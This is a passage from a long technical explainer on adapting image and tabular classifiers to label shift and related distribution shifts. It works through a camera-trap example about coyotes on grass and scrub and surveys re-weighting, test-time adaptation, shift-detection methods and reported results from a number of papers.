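3. Estimate the confusion matrix C and the shares of target predictions μ, then find the weights that minimise ½‖μ − Cw‖², subject to w(y) ≥ 0 and Σ_y w(y) p_s(y) = 1.
4. Move halfway from the old weights to the new ones and repeat from step 2.

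The constraints prevent the negative proportions that BBSE can return, but nothing guarantees that the weights converge to the true ones. Suppose the features already match the unweighted source perfectly and the classifier makes no errors there. It labels half the target pictures "coyote", so step 3 returns weights of 1 and the estimate stays at 50 per cent coyotes, although the true figure is 10. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the algorithm leaves any weights that produce a perfect match in this way unchanged, whether or not they are correct.

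Even with correct class weights, perfectly matching the overall feature distributions of the two sites doesn't guarantee that they match within each class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that it does if the classes form separate clusters in the feature space and each class stays in its own cluster at both sites. Unlabelled pictures can show that clusters exist, but not which class each cluster contains at the new site.

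In their experiments, re-weighting improved DANN by 1 to 3 percentage points on four standard image collections. The gains were larger when they kept only 30 per cent of the source examples in half the classes, which made the class proportions differ more between source and target. In that setting, accuracy on VisDA, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real, was 49.0 per cent without adaptation, 52.9 with DANN, 60.2 with DANN and estimated weights, and 62.1 with DANN and the true weights.

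On digits altered in the same way, they used the true weights to test which part of the method was responsible. DANN scored 83.2 per cent. Weighting only the classifier's loss gave 84.5 per cent, and weighting only the alignment gave 94.4 per cent, almost the same as weighting both. This supports the theory that aligning to the wrong mixture causes most of the damage.

These scores are optimistic because each is the best test accuracy reached during training. *RLSbench*, which selected models without target labels, reported less favourable results for re-weighted DANN.

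### Assuming a form for the change

An older approach is to assume how P(x|y) changes and estimate that change together with the class proportions. As Zhao and colleagues note, Zhang and colleagues in 2013 and Gong and colleagues in 2016 showed that this can correct both changes when P(x|y) changes within a parametric family. One such family is a location-scale change, in which the values for class y are multiplied by a_y and moved by d_y:

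x_t = a_y x_s + d_y

In the earlier example, a brighter flash added 1.5 to class means of 1 and −1. With 10 per cent coyotes, the target values have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 1.36. An offset of −0.1 with 90 per cent coyotes would give the same mean and variance. The shape of the distribution shows which explanation is right, because the first gives a longer tail of bright values and the second a longer tail of dark ones. BN-adapt could not tell them apart, because it uses only the mean and variance.

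More flexible models are harder to identify. If each class can have its own offset, the same target could consist of 10 per cent other animals, shifted up by 3.5, and 90 per cent coyotes, shifted down by 0.5. The two explanations predict exactly the same unlabelled data, and only a limit on the size of the offsets can rule one out.

A location-scale change is plausible for brightness or a scanner's settings. It describes a change from grass to scrub poorly, because that change alters how often two quite different kinds of picture occur rather than shifting or stretching a single distribution.

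### Using shape to choose target pictures

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) separates content from nuisance without background labels or a model of the change. Its method, Destroy Your Object (DeYO), builds on TENT. TENT and its variants rely on confident predictions, but a network can be confident because of the background. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds, the most confident quarter of predictions in the worst group was the least accurate.

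DeYO adds a second test, which cuts each picture into patches, shuffles them and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Shuffling destroys the animal's shape but leaves much of the ground's texture, so a small fall suggests that the network was relying on the ground. DeYO trains only on pictures with a confident prediction and a large fall, and gives more weight to those that score highest on both.

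The table gives accuracies, in per cent, on Waterbirds and on coloured digits whose colours are misleading at the target:

| Method | Digits, average | Digits, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4 | 20.1 | 83.2 | 64.9 |
| TENT | 57.1 | 9.8 | 83.0 | 54.1 |
| SENTRY | 63.2 | 15.8 | 85.8 | 60.9 |
| DeYO | 78.2 | 67.4 | 87.4 | 73.9 |

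DeYO raised worst-group accuracy, while the other methods in the table lowered it. Both datasets have re-mixed backgrounds, which is the easier case. DeYO also doesn't require independence, and the remaining gap between average and worst-group accuracy shows that errors still depend on the background. BBSE could therefore still be biased after DeYO.

Another test combined severe image corruption with changing class proportions. DeYO raised one standard network's average accuracy from 30.6 to 43.9 per cent, while TENT lowered it to 24.7. But for one corruption, zoom blur, DeYO lowered accuracy from 24.9 to 13.2 per cent.

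The method also assumes that shape defines the class. This is reasonable for birds, but probably less so for tissue slides, where fine texture can be important to the diagnosis.

Ordinary training settings may matter too. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) divide the input into core features, which have a fixed distribution given the class, and spurious features, which don't, much like c and b here. They found that networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on the spurious features across several datasets, including Waterbirds. Their explanation involves training examples that go against the spurious correlation, such as a coyote on scrub, and that the network confidently gets wrong. Such examples made up 2.5 to 10 per cent of the training data in their synthetic and partly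 synthetic datasets. If the source data had no such examples, the network would have none of these errors to correct.

### What invariance costs

A classifier that ignores the background loses useful information if the background is also a reliable clue at the new site. In the two-cue example, ignoring the ground lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points if nothing changes between sites. It raises accuracy only if the ground's reliability at the new site falls below 80 per cent.

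Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier does not, in general, have the best worst-case performance. An invariant classifier leaves out any feature that depends on both the class and b, even if the feature is useful at every site. For example, the mountain hare's white winter coat is evidence for the species wherever the classifier is used, but a classifier that must be invariant to snow can't use it.

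Even within-class independence can be too strict a requirement. In the medical example of Cheng and colleagues, symptoms vary with age, so a classifier whose scores must be independent of age within each class has to ignore some of the information in the symptoms. Veitch and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is this kind of case, where the content and the nuisance share a cause.

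The objection is weaker when the aim is to estimate class proportions. With 1,000 target pictures, 10 per cent of them coyotes, BBSE has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points if the classifier uses only shape. With the classifier that relies on the ground, the standard error would be about 1.5 points if the backgrounds stayed the same. But if grass goes from 90 to 88 per cent of the coyote pictures and from 10 to 12 per cent of the other pictures, the second classifier's estimate is biased by 2 points, enough to cancel its advantage.

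A wildlife agency could estimate the proportions with a classifier that ignores the background, then label individual pictures with another that predicts the background along with the label.

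## Can the background be treated as part of the label?

An agency that labels its training pictures by background as well as species can adapt its classifier to a new mix of species and backgrounds. Suppose it records whether each animal stands on grass or scrub. The classifier then learns four categories: coyote on grass, coyote on scrub, other animal on grass and other animal on scrub. A label-shift method estimates how common each category is at the new site.

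### Predicting pairs instead of classes

Let z be the recorded background. If P(x|y,z) is the same at both sites, then

P_t(x|y) = Σ_z P_s(x|y,z) p_t(z|y)

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that P(x|y,z), the distribution of images given the label y and background z, stays fixed between sites. Coyotes on grass have to look the same at both sites, and so do coyotes on scrub. But coyotes may stand on scrub more often at one site than at the other, which changes P(x|y). Sun and colleagues call their premise the expanded label-shift assumption, because it is ordinary label shift with the pair (y,z) in place of the label.

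Their method, Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation, needs both labels for the source pictures and neither for the target pictures. The steps are:

1. Train a classifier to predict the pair (y,z), with an adjustment that makes its scores correspond to equally common pairs.
2. Multiply by the source proportions p_s(y,z) to recover the source probabilities, and calibrate them on held-out source pictures.
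3. Estimate p_t(y,z) from the unlabelled target pictures by expectation-maximisation (EM).
4. Re-weight the probabilities: P_t(y,z|x) ∝ P_s(y,z|x) p_t(y,z) / p_s(y,z).
5. Add up the results over z to get P_t(y|x).

The first step includes the adjustment because a network can otherwise fit a strong spurious correlation and learn little about the animals themselves, which re-weighting cannot fix afterwards. The calibration is the bias-corrected temperature scaling of Alexandari and colleagues, and the EM procedure is that of Saerens and colleagues, applied to pairs. If there are many pairs and few pictures, Sun and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to each pair's count. A further site requires only the last three steps, so the agency can use one trained network everywhere.

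### The two-cue example with the background recorded

At the site with 10 per cent coyotes, BBSE estimated 50 per cent and MLLS 36.5 per cent, because half the pictures showed grass. With the background recorded, grass and scrub become two separate label-shift problems. The animal's shape suggests a coyote in 26 per cent of the pictures on each kind of ground, so the proportion of coyotes on each is

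(0.26 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.1

EM starts from the source proportions and reaches the same answer gradually. Its successive estimates of the overall share of coyotes are 43, 34 and 25 per cent, and they approach 10. The estimate for scrub is correct from the first round, because coyotes make up 10 per cent of the scrub pictures at both sites. The estimate for grass has to fall from 90 per cent to 10.

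If grass is behind 30 per cent of the coyotes and 70 per cent of the other animals, BBSE estimates that 70 per cent of the animals are coyotes. Using animal-background pairs as labels gives 4.5 per cent coyotes on grass and 20.6 per cent on scrub. Grass appears in 66 per cent of the pictures, so the overall figure is again 10 per cent.

Re-weighting with the background as part of the label also gives correct probabilities for individual pictures. At the original target, the share of coyotes among pictures on grass falls from 90 to 10 per cent, which divides the odds of coyote by 81. For a coyote-like shape on grass, the odds fall from 36:1 to 4:9, a probability of 31 per cent. Ordinary re-weighting with the true class proportions gave 80 per cent.

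A classifier that used only shape also estimated the proportion correctly, so recording the background doesn't improve that estimate here. It does help label pictures where the background is informative. Suppose half the animals at another site are coyotes, with scrub behind 90 per cent of the coyotes and 10 per cent of the other animals. The source-only classifier, which relies on grass, is right 10 per cent of the time, and the shape-only classifier is right 80 per cent of the time. The adapted classifier can learn that scrub now indicates a coyote, and is right 90 per cent of the time.

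### Digits and chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues found this pattern on Colored MNIST, where the classes were the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 and the colours were red and green. They mixed two extreme distributions,

p_λ(y,z) = (1 − λ) p_0(y,z) + λ p_1(y,z)

In p_0 the colour always agrees with the class, and in p_1 it always disagrees. Training used λ = 0.05, and testing used 21 values of λ from 0 to 1, with EM run on 64 or 512 unlabelled images at a time.

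The source-only classifier's AUC fell steadily as λ moved away from the training value. The AUC of classifiers trained to ignore colour stayed about the same across all values of λ. The adapted classifier matched them at λ = 0.5, where colour carries no information, and did better towards both ends of the range. Using 512 images instead of 64 brought its results closer to those obtained from the true pair proportions.

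The second experiment used CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and z was the patient's sex. A simple classifier using features from a pretrained X-ray model recognised sex with an AUC of 0.973 and effusion with an AUC of 0.861, so sex was easier to learn. Sun and colleagues again used 21 mixtures, with 512 test images in each, and the three kinds of classifier ranked as before.

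Without calibration, AUCs fell and varied more between runs. The adapted classifier also fell well behind the version given the true pair proportions, which suggests that calibration mainly helps EM estimate those proportions.

Both experiments drew every target from the same collection as the source, so P(x|y,z) stayed fixed by design, but it may change between two hospitals. Using sex as evidence for a diagnosis may also be unacceptable, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some equal-treatment rules forbid it.

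### Gains and losses on four benchmarks

Sun and colleagues also used four standard datasets whose test sets have their own mix of pairs. The table gives average accuracies in per cent. "Equal groups" is a classifier trained on the same number of examples from each pair, which reduces its dependence on z.

| Dataset | Class | z | Largest pair, source → target | Source-only | Equal groups | Adapted |
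|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour | sex | 44 → 49 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| Waterbirds | land or water bird | land or water background | 73 → 39 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences | negation words | 49 → 49 | 82.7 | 72.2 | 82.6 |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of a minority group | 55 → 65 | 88.0 | 79.6 | 85.0 |

The mix of pairs hardly changes in CelebA and MultiNLI, so adaptation had little to correct. In Waterbirds, birds on the "wrong" background become much more common at the target, and adaptation raised accuracy by 2 percentage points.

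On CivilComments, where the most common pair of label and background becomes even more common in the target data, adapting the classifier lowered average accuracy by 3 points. Sun and colleagues explain that ordinary training had rewarded the source-only network for learning features suited to that pair, and that adjusting the proportions could not make up for this advantage. They did not repeat the test with the true pair proportions, so poor estimates may also have contributed. The adapted classifier did recognise more of the toxic comments, about 70 per cent compared with a little over half for the source-only classifier.

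Adapting to the target proportions favours common pairs over rare ones. CelebA models tuned for the pair with the lowest accuracy classified 85 per cent of that pair's images correctly before adaptation and 51 per cent afterwards. The paper's own comparisons of worst-group accuracy use the unadapted version, which treats all pairs as roughly equally common.

### Other versions of the assumption

Several researchers assume that P(x|y,z) stays fixed, but they differ in how they choose z and where it must be known. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) introduced sparse joint shift, in which z consists of a few of the input's own features that don't have to be identified in advance.

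| Assumption | What may change | z |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded label shift (Sun and colleagues) | p(y,z) | chosen in advance, recorded at the source |
| Sparse joint shift (Chen and colleagues) | p(y,z) | a few features, found by the method |
| Conditional probability shift (*A generalized approach to label shift*) | p(y\|z), with or without p(z) | chosen in advance, recorded at both sites |
| Group-label shift (Cheng and colleagues) | p(y,z), by a factor of a set form | chosen in advance, recorded at both sites |

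Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, looks for weights w(z,y) that make the source inputs match the target inputs, with z limited to a few features. This limit is necessary because, if more than half the features can shift, two explanations of the target may have no unshifted feature in common, and unlabelled data cannot show which is correct. The unshifted features must also distinguish the classes, as the animal's shape does in the two-cue example.

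SEES is mainly for predicting how a classifier's accuracy will change at the target. In one simulation, 40 per cent of people in both age groups tested positive for COVID-19 at the source. At the target, 50 per cent of younger people and 80 per cent of older people did. The classifier's accuracy differed between source and target by 15.5 percentage points. SEES identified age as the shifted feature and estimated a difference of 16.7 points, while BBSE estimated 26.3 and a covariate-shift method estimated 1.6.

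Chen and colleagues also tested natural changes, using data on employment and income from different American states and on insurance from different years. They averaged the error in the predicted change of accuracy over all pairs of states or years. In percentage points, the errors were:

| Data | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | BBSE | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
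| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

This is better evidence than a simulated shift, because nobody arranged for P(x|y,z) to stay fixed. But the data are tables with a modest number of named columns. A change from grass to scrub affects thousands of pixels, so it isn't sparse in this sense.

Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, removes this obstacle in principle by letting z be any function of the input, such as the type of ground in a picture, though someone still has to supply the function. He also points out inconsistencies in the SEES algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution.

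*A generalized approach to label shift* concentrates on changes in p(y|z). If p(z) alone changes, P(y|x,z) stays the same and the source classifier needs no correction. Otherwise,

P_t(y|x,z) ∝ P_s(y|x,z) p_t(y|z) / p_s(y|z)

The corrected probabilities do not depend on how common each background is. The method models p(y|z) with a regression, which allows z to be a number such as age. It uses EM to estimate the regression coefficients at the target site.

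Treating the background as part of the label can also detect changes that leave the overall class proportions the same. Suppose a disease affects 20 per cent of younger and 40 per cent of older patients at the source, and 10 and 50 per cent at the target. With equal numbers in each age group, the overall rate is 30 per cent at both sites. A label-shift method given the true overall rates would change nothing, although within each age group the same symptoms now imply a different probability of disease than at the source.

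The researchers tested the method on records from intensive care, sampling patients to create the shift. For chronic lung disease, the source had a 10 per cent rate in patients both under and over 60. The target kept this rate for younger patients and raised it for older ones. Balanced accuracies in per cent were:

| Rate in older patients at the target | No correction | BBSE with retraining | MLLS | SEES | New method |
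|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52.7 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 64.1 |
| 80% | 52.4 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 77.4 | 84.2 |

At an 80 per cent rate, a rule that called every patient over 60 ill would have a balanced accuracy of about 85 per cent if the age groups were of equal size, so most of the gain in the last figure probably comes from learning the new link between age and disease. The method still had to find this link without target labels, which MLLS could not do. SEES did slightly better than the new method when the source rate was 20 per cent and the shift was large.

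Cheng and colleagues describe the change in each pair by a formula with few parameters:

p_t(y,z) / p_s(y,z) = exp(α_y + β_y·z)

They first fit the source class probabilities by logistic regression, then choose α and β so that re-weighting the source inputs best accounts for how they differ from the target inputs. Setting β to zero gives label shift. The parameters have a unique solution only if the other features are still informative about the class in enough of the groups. For example, if every picture on scrub is too dark to show an animal's shape, you cannot tell from unlabelled pictures how many coyotes are there.

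Cheng and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, where 95 per cent of the birds in the training set appear on their usual background. Water birds made up 22.2 per cent of the target. Averaging the source-only classifier's probabilities put this share at 31.6 per cent, with an interval of 28.5 to 33.0. Cheng and colleagues' two estimates were 21.2 and 24.1 per cent, and both intervals contained the true figure. Accuracy rose from 73.8 to 90.7 per cent, compared with 93.6 for a classifier trained on target labels. These accuracies are not comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, because Cheng and colleagues used a simple classifier on fixed image features.

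### When nobody has recorded the background

Recording z for every training picture is expensive, but a small sample may be enough. Sun and colleagues removed most of the z labels, trained a model on the rest and used its predictions to fill in the missing ones. With about 94 per cent missing, average accuracy on Waterbirds was 95.1 per cent, almost unchanged. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.4 per cent and worst-group accuracy from 79.3 to 66.6 per cent. The validation sets kept all their z labels, which a site with few labels would not have.

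Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, consider data with no record of z at all. They assume that hidden subgroups, such as levels of income, occur in different proportions at two hospitals, and that everything within a subgroup stays the same. With u for the subgroup, the target probabilities are

P_t(y|x) ∝ Σ_u P_s(y|x,u) P_s(u|x) p_t(u) / p_s(u)

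This is the same kind of re-weighting as before. The difficulty is to find the probabilities involving u without ever observing it.

Their solution requires two extra kinds of source data. One is a proxy, a noisy sign of the subgroup with no other link to the data, such as the region where a patient lives. The other is a concept, such as a physician's summary of the signs of infection, which must carry the whole effect of the input on the label within each subgroup. The method then identifies the subgroups from how the proxy and the input vary together, with and without a given label. The order of the subgroups remains unknown, but the formula doesn't need it because it sums over them.

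In a simulation with 10,000 examples, one hidden subgroup grew from 10 to 90 per cent. The AUCs at the target were:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Source-only | 0.686 |
| Label-shift weights from the true class proportions | 0.685 |
| BBSE | 0.679 |
| Hidden subgroups, with concept and proxy | 0.813 |
| Subgroups observed at the source | 0.917 |
| Trained on target labels | 0.919 |

However, AUC is a poor test of the two label-shift methods. With two classes, exact re-weighting multiplies every picture's odds by the same number. This leaves the ranking of the pictures unchanged, so it cannot raise the AUC. Weights that depend on the subgroup can change the ranking. In the last two rows, knowing the subgroups at the source helped nearly as much as having target labels.

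Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that suitable concepts and proxies may not exist, and that their assumptions are mostly untestable because nobody observes the subgroup. A version of their model without the required structure did no better than the source-only classifier. Sun and colleagues mention an alternative by Jiang and Veitch that uses several source sites instead of recorded backgrounds but needs some labelled examples from the target.

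### Rare pairs and unseen backgrounds

Tasche proves that if sparse joint shift holds for a set of features z, it also holds for any larger set that contains z. Adding weather and time of day to z therefore keeps the assumption true if it was true for ground alone, and may make it true if it was false. But if z includes the whole input, every possible change satisfies the assumption, and it no longer helps to identify the class proportions.

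Each addition to z also divides the source and target data into smaller groups. In iWildCam, treating each of the 323 cameras as a background would create 58,786 pairs of camera and class across the 182 classes, most with few pictures or none. In the two-cue example, the estimated share of coyotes on a kind of ground with only 20 target pictures would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

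A formula like that of Cheng and colleagues reduces the number of unknowns. With two classes and five yes-or-no features, there are 64 pairs but only 12 parameters. But the formula assumes that each feature multiplies a class's frequency independently of the others. If coyotes avoid snow only at night, the formula will be wrong unless z includes a separate term for snowy nights.

If a pair of animal and background is absent from the source, EM cannot estimate how common it is at the target. Suppose that the source in the two-cue example had many pictures of scrub but none of a coyote on scrub. The classifier would give that pair a probability of zero, and EM, which starts from the source proportions, would never raise it. EM would count every coyote on scrub at the target as another animal and estimate 5 per cent coyotes instead of 10, however many pictures the agency collected.

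When the target site has a new background such as snow, the source data contain no pairs that include it. Tasche's results don't cover this case, because they require that anything impossible at the source is also impossible at the target. A classifier trained on grass and scrub divides its probability between those two even when a picture shows snow, so the snowy pictures distort the estimates for both. Sun and colleagues say their method is unlikely to help with changes in the inputs that z does not capture. If the agency can borrow labelled pictures of each species on similar snow from another site, it can add snow as a value of z and retrain the classifier.

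## Can a broken assumption be detected at a new site?

An agency would like to know whether the label-shift assumption holds at a new camera before trusting a method's result there. Unlabelled pictures can sometimes show that the assumption is false, but they can't confirm it.

### When no mixture of the source classes fits

Under label shift, some mixture of the source classes must reproduce the target pictures. If none does, then P(x|y) has changed. In the two-cue example with 10 per cent coyotes, the best fit was the MLLS estimate of 36.5 per cent, and it is a poor one:

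| Shape suggests | Ground | Share predicted by the fit (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| coyote | grass | 28 | 13 |
| coyote | scrub | 14 | 13 |
| other animal | grass | 12 | 37 |
| other animal | scrub | 46 | 37 |

The fit predicts that about 6 of 50 pictures will show an animal on grass with another animal's shape, but about 18 would. A chi-squared test would almost certainly reject label shift. The agency wouldn't need to know about the grass, because the classifier gives each of the four kinds of picture a different probability.

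The test fails if the agency keeps only the final answers of the classifier that relies on the ground, because a mixture with 50 per cent coyotes fits them perfectly. Two classes and two possible answers give one number to fit and one unknown proportion, which leaves no data to check the assumption.

The only possible warning is a flagged share that no mix of the source classes could produce. At the drier site with 5 per cent coyotes, the classifier flags 7.75 per cent of the pictures, less than the 10 per cent expected with no coyotes, so BBSE returned −3 per cent. An estimator restricted to values between 0 and 1 hides this warning.

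*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) presents a formal test that uses classifier scores. The test takes the source site's score distributions, one for each of the two classes, and finds the mixture of them that is closest to the target site's distribution. It then measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the mixture and the target. Simulating datasets in which the assumption holds shows how often chance alone produces a gap that large.

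In one of their simulations, the source scores have a mean of 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, with a standard deviation of 1. At the target, 60 per cent of the examples are positive. The distribution of scores for positives is unchanged, but the mean for negatives varies. If that mean rises to 2, negatives have the same score distribution as positives, and a mixture with 100 per cent positives fits perfectly. The test then can't detect the broken assumption, although the estimate is 40 percentage points too high.

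A smaller change can also be hard to detect. If the mean for negatives rises to 1, the closest mixture has 80 per cent positives, which is 20 points too many. Yet its cumulative distribution stays within about 4 percentage points of the true one. The usual threshold for such tests is roughly 1.36/√m for m target scores, so an analyst would need about a thousand scores to detect the difference.

The test can also reject label shift when the estimated class proportions are correct. In the earlier example, blurred pictures go from 20 to 40 per cent of each class. Every mixture of the source classes is 20 per cent blurred, so the test rejects label shift, but maximum likelihood still gives the correct class proportions.

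### Two sites that look the same without labels

Some changes cannot be detected from unlabelled pictures, however many pictures are collected. Suppose that a second site has 30 per cent coyotes, and that its camera hangs high in a tree, so many coyotes look like other animals from above. As at the first site, half the animals in each class stand on grass, independently of their shape.

| | First site (%) | Second site (%) |
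|---|---|---|
| Coyotes among all animals | 10 | 30 |
| Coyotes with a coyote-like shape | 80 | 40 |
| Other animals with a coyote-like shape | 20 | 20 |
| All pictures with a coyote-like shape | 26 | 26 |

Each of the four kinds of picture is as common at one site as at the other, so any method that uses only source data and unlabelled target pictures must give the same estimate for both sites. BBSE with the shape-only classifier gives 10 per cent, which is right at the first site and 20 percentage points too low at the second.

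More generally, let r(x) be the share of coyotes among target pictures that look like x. Any function with values between 0 and 1 is possible, and it implies a proportion of coyotes, π, and a distribution of coyote pictures:

π = ∫ r(x) p_t(x) dx  and  P_t(x|coyote) = r(x) p_t(x) / π

Changing r changes each class's proportion and appearance but leaves p_t(x) the same. This is true even if the new pictures match the source pictures exactly, since a change in appearance can offset a change in proportions.

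The same problem arises in regression, where the aim is to predict a number. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) studies an outcome that is the sum of a hidden cause C₁, a visible cause C₂ and noise. A third variable, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, is an indirect clue to the hidden cause, much as grass is a clue to coyotes. Extra noise in C₁ and extra noise in X have exactly the same effect on the distribution of the visible variables, C₂ and X.

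Suppose that an analyst fits two predictors while every cause and noise term has a variance of 1, and that noise with a variance of 4 then enters one of the variables. The mean squared errors are:

| Extra noise in | Predictor with C₂ only | Predictor with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| the hidden cause, C₁ | 6 | 2.5 |
| the clue, X | 2 | 2.5 |

The analyst should keep X in the first case and drop it in the second, but the unlabelled data are the same in both. Zuo and Wang conclude that no rule based on unlabelled data can give the right choice in both cases.

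Their method applies when different shifts do leave different traces. It learns from several labelled environments which variables to trust, given summaries such as variances and correlations. On bicycle rentals in Washington, with each day as an environment, it had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all the weather variables. A more flexible method that adjusted every coefficient to the day did better, at 30.4. An agency with many labelled cameras could similarly learn which changes in the pictures usually accompany poor predictions, but only if the background had misled the classifier at some of those cameras.

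### Tests for any change at all

Much of the literature on "detecting label shift" assumes that P(x|y) is fixed rather than testing whether it is. Lipton and colleagues make this assumption when they compare the classifier's outputs at the two sites to test whether the class proportions have changed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) also relies on it when it treats a change in p(x) as evidence of a change in p(y).

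In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used similar tests to look for any change in p(x). They reduced each image to a short summary, compared the summaries from source and target, and counted a difference as a detection if it was significant at the 5 per cent level. They tried several kinds of summary on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with simulated shifts of different strengths that affected 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the images.

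The classifier's probabilities worked best overall, with a separate test for each class and a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. They detected 47 per cent of the shifts with 100 target images, 70 per cent with 1,000 and 79 per cent with 10,000. With only the predicted classes, the rates were 22, 46 and 57 per cent. Detection rates with the probabilities depended strongly on the kind of shift:

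| Simulated change | 100 images (%) | 1,000 images (%) | 10,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class becomes rarer | 7 | 40 | 70 |
| Slight noise | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate rotation, displacement and zoom | 67 | 90 | 100 |
| The same, and one class becomes rarer | 93 | 100 | 100 |

The first change is pure label shift and the next two are pure changes in appearance, but the test result is "changed" for all three. The test can also miss a shift in which both the label proportions and the appearance change. In the two-cue example, the classifier that uses the ground as its cue labels half the pictures "coyote" at both sites, so a test on its outputs finds no difference.

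A detected change may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this did not noticeably affect the classifier.

One suggested way to judge whether a shift is harmful is to train a network to tell target images from source images, then label the images it most confidently assigns to the target. If the original classifier does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. These labels are a poor basis for estimating class proportions, though, because the images are chosen for being unlike the source, not at random.

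### A new scanner or a new disease rate

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to identify which kind of change has occurred without target labels. They combine a test on the classifier's outputs with one on image features from a self-supervised network, which learns from images without labels. If either test finds a difference, the procedure continues:

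1. Estimate the disease rate at the target with a label-shift method.
2. Resample the labelled reference images to match that rate.
3. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ, attribute the change to the disease rate alone.
4. If they still differ, the appearance has changed. If the outputs differed before the resampling and no longer do, the disease rate has changed as well.

The team tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They simulated changes by resampling the images to alter disease rates, the share of women, or the mix of breast-density classes, scanners or data sources. They repeated each test 200 times, with 1,000 or 2,000 reference images, or 1,000 mammography exams of four images each.

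The procedure correctly identified 85 per cent of pure changes in class proportions with 500 target images, and 95 per cent with 1,000. It correctly identified an average of 89 per cent of changes of scanner or data source with 500 images or 250 exams. When both kinds of change occurred together, it was right 85 per cent of the time with 1,000 images. When nothing had changed, the false alarm rate was close to the expected 5 per cent, except on mammograms, where it was somewhat higher.

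The first step is the weak point because it estimates the disease rate by assuming label shift, and the later steps use that estimate to check for other changes. At the drier site, only the backgrounds have changed, but BBSE estimates 28 per cent coyotes instead of 50. If the agency resamples the source pictures to 28 per cent coyotes, the classifier flags 32.5 per cent of them, the same share as at the target. The features still differ because of the scrub, so the procedure wrongly reports a change in proportions as well as appearance. Comparing the classifier's full probabilities, as Roschewitz and colleagues do, might expose the error, but only if no mixture of the source classes fits the target's probabilities.

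Their experiments may have contained few cases of this kind. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected only 25 per cent of scanner changes. On chest X-rays, it detected less than 5 per cent of changes in the share of women. A change that has little effect on the outputs also adds little bias to the estimated disease rate. A scanner that makes healthy lungs look diseased would be a harder test. The experiments also simulated sites by re-mixing images from existing collections, so the results may not apply to a scanner not represented in the reference images.

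The procedure also cannot distinguish a change of scanner from a change in the patient population. Hospital records can help if they include the scanner model and the patients' age and sex, but they cannot reveal a change that nobody recorded.

### What a few local labels buy

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, if any shift is possible, source labels and unlabelled data from the new site do not determine how a classifier scores each class there, but a labelled sample from the new site does. Estimating these scores for K classes to within an error of ε requires a number of labels proportional to K log K / ε², so halving the error takes four times as many labels.

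With 100 labelled coyotes from the new site, a true-positive rate near 0.9 has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, so a fall from 90 to 60 per cent, as at the drier site, would be obvious. A fall to 85 per cent could easily be chance, but it would bias the BBSE estimate by only about 3 points at a site where half the images are of coyotes.

The agency must find those 100 coyotes without using the classifier. If it checks only the pictures that the classifier flags, it will find only coyotes that the classifier detected, and the true-positive rate will appear to be 100 per cent. To find 100 coyotes by random sampling at a site where 10 per cent of pictures show them, it would have to label about 1,000 pictures. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* also accounts separately for this search for rare classes.

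A random sample also gives the proportion of coyotes directly, without any confusion matrix. For n labelled pictures and a very large number of unlabelled ones, the two standard errors are

direct count: √(π(1 − π)/n)

BBSE with local error rates: √([π TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − π) FPR(1 − FPR)]/n) / (TPR − FPR)

A third method groups the labelled pictures by the classifier's answer and finds the share of coyotes in each group. It then weights these shares by how common each answer is among all the target pictures. With 200 random labels and local error rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the standard errors in percentage points are:

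| Coyotes at the site | Direct count | BBSE with local error rates | Coyote share within each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

None of these estimates assumes anything about the source. BBSE is better than the direct count only when coyotes make up between about 17 and 83 per cent of the animals. At the drier site, where the classifier's rates are 0.6 and 0.05, the direct count is better at every proportion. BBSE with the source rates was wrong by 22 points there, and even five or six random labels would give an estimate with a standard error of about that size.

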